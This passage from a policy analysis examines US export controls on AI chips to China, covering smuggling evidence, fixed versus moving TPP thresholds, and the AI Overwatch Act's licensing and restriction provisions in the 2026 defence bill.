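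While Chinese chips are scarce, keeping foreign chips out helps Huawei mainly later, by raising its profits and improving its software, and nobody knows by how much. Selling reduced chips therefore seems to have done little to slow Chinese chipmakers, and refusing to sell probably speeds them up somewhat. By contrast, an H200 is useful to a Chinese developer as soon as it arrives.

Since mid-2026 it has also become hard to blame Washington for Huawei's protected market, because the H200s in Hong Kong had US licences and Beijing kept them out.

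### The argument from leaks

Both camps cite smuggling as evidence. Representative Gregory Meeks later said that Huang had conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Huang maintained in writing that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold chips to a buyer it expected to divert them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List.

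Sceptics conclude from smuggling that the controls cannot work, and hawks conclude that they need better enforcement. The known cases are too small to prove the sceptics right. The largest that prosecutors have alleged involved about $2.5 billion of servers, only some of which went on to China, while the chips that BIS has approved are worth about ten times as much. Undetected smuggling could be larger. Prices are better evidence because they reflect how much smugglers bring in. In October 2026, an H200 server in mainland China cost more than four times the official price of its chips, and nobody would pay that if illegal imports were plentiful, though part of the markup comes from Beijing's import limits and the worldwide shortage.

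Chips can also leak through the licensing system itself, because limits by customer depend on how well customers are checked. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times investigation that found Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, some with ties to blacklisted firms or to the Chinese military's suppliers.

### A fixed limit or a moving one

A limit of 4,800 TPP becomes stricter as chips improve, even if the rule doesn't change. When BIS chose it in 2022, the limit was 30% of the TPP of the H100, the best chip then on its way to market. It is 8% of a Blackwell B300's TPP, partly because 4-bit arithmetic raises the B300's figure.

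The alternative to a fixed ceiling is a limit that moves with the best US chip. The January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 is 35% of a B300's TPP. If the best chip's TPP doubled to 120,000, a limit set at 35% would rise to 42,000, while a fixed ceiling would stay at 21,000.

Fixed ceiling: 21,000 ÷ 120,000 = 17.5% of the best chip

Moving ceiling: 35% × 120,000 = 42,000 TPP

With a limit of 42,000, both the B30A that Nvidia proposed in 2025 (30,000) and the full B200 (36,000) would qualify. President Trump suggested something like this when he spoke of selling Blackwell chips in two or three years.

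A moving limit keeps Chinese companies the same proportion behind and leaves American companies with a product to sell. But the absolute gap between the limit and the best chip still grows, from 39,000 to 78,000 in this example, and China's supply improves at the pace of American chip design, even if its own industry makes no progress. A fixed limit widens the American lead every year without any political decision, but it makes less sense as it ages. It begins to cover ordinary consumer products, and once Chinese factories can make better chips in quantity, refusing to sell no longer denies China anything. The 910C already has two and a half times the 4,800 limit.

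A third choice would be to tie the limit to the best chip that Huawei can make in volume. The United States would then never sell China a chip far better than those it could buy at home. This would make sense for an administration that wants market share, but officials would need reliable figures for Chinese production, and the leaked and published estimates for Huawei differ by half.

Congress has preferred fixed numbers. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, but negotiators later removed it from that year's defence bill. The act would have made it US policy to refuse licences for chips "with a total processing power of 4,800 or above" (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would also have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for weaker chips.

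### The AI Overwatch Act

The successor to that bill is close to becoming law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act on 30 April 2026, three months after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's version 42 to 2. The lobbying group FDD Action (2026) endorsed it the same day. By mid-July the bill was in the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking equipment from US allies.

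The defence bill then stalled. Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July in a 50–46 vote, over the Iran war and the bill's cost, and eight days later the House passed its own, largely party-line version by 219 to 206 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House version had no comparable limits on chips (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

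Trouble at Nvidia changed the politics. In early November Huang acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly considered a Chinese asset. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded, and Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. Leaders of both parties then backed chip limits. The White House, which had not endorsed the Act, added provisions on Chinese access to US chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

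Senator Tim Scott gave his approval on 3 December, and all three bills have since been due to go into the final package with minimal changes. Eastland expected the package to be released within days, and neither chamber had voted on it. In the same week, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in a defence bill because he wants the spending.

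The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, divides data-centre chips into "covered" chips, which would need a licence for China, and "restricted" chips, which could not get one.

| | Covered: licence needed | Restricted: licence always refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any data-centre chip | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | TPP of 21,000; or 1,600 with a density of 21 |
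| Memory and links | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, interconnect of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s combined | No limit |
| Chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 | As above | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 |

The upper limits are existing policy written into law. The 21,000 figure is the January rule's ceiling, and the density limit of 21 is just above the H200's 19.45. Banks describes the Act as codifying the controls in the H200 rule (Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). So the most prominent hawks in the Senate and the administration draw the line in the same place. They disagree about who may move it and how freely officials may license the chips below it.

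Below the line, the Commerce Department would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees 30 days before approving it, and certify that the sale would not help China's military or reduce the supply of chips to Americans. Under the House version as introduced, Congress could block a licence by joint resolution within those 30 days. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. The Senate text includes only the notice and the certifications. Still, officials would have to put their reasons in writing, which they did not do when they approved 879,000 chips this year.

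Sources differ on how long the ban on the strongest chips would last. The April text set no end date. A July report on Banks's website, Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), describes a ban shortened from two years to 18 months, and Eastland says the final version sets at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in the drafts that circulated in November. The April text would also have cancelled every existing licence for covered chips when the Act became law, and refused new ones until officials had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, with no deadline for doing so. Banks's July summary mentions the strategy but neither the cancellation nor the pause. If those provisions have survived, the H200 and MI325X approvals would lapse.

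That strategy would have to answer a central question in the dispute, which is whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. Commerce could not begin changing the bill's technical limits until two years after delivering the strategy, and would need a majority vote of an interagency committee to do so. In practice, the limits would therefore stay fixed for longer than most chip generations last.

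The third row of the table matters most to a chip designer. A company could still apply to sell China an old chip such as the H200, but any data-centre chip it launched after 1 January 2026 would be banned if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or at a much lower TPP if it was dense. That would close a gap in the January rule, which might have let a maker design a new chip just under the ceiling and sell it at home before exporting it to China. A small Blackwell chip would also be banned, because its density would be far above 21.

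A new chip like the H20 would be in a slightly better position. With a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.91, it would not be restricted, so Commerce could license it despite its fast memory. However, the January rule's cap would still leave a China-only product with no allowance under case-by-case review. Without a licence, the best new data-centre chip for China would combine the H20's computing power with memory slower than 1,400 gigabytes per second. If its memory ran at 1,398 gigabytes per second, like the RTX PRO 5500's, the combined limit would leave about 300 for its links, a third of what the H20 had.

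The Act would at least publish these numbers, so a new entrant could look them up. Its memory limit matches the 1,400 usually attributed to the April 2025 letters. The Act also excludes any chip that its maker does not design or market for data centres, so it would not cover the workstation cards that Chinese companies are ordering by the million.
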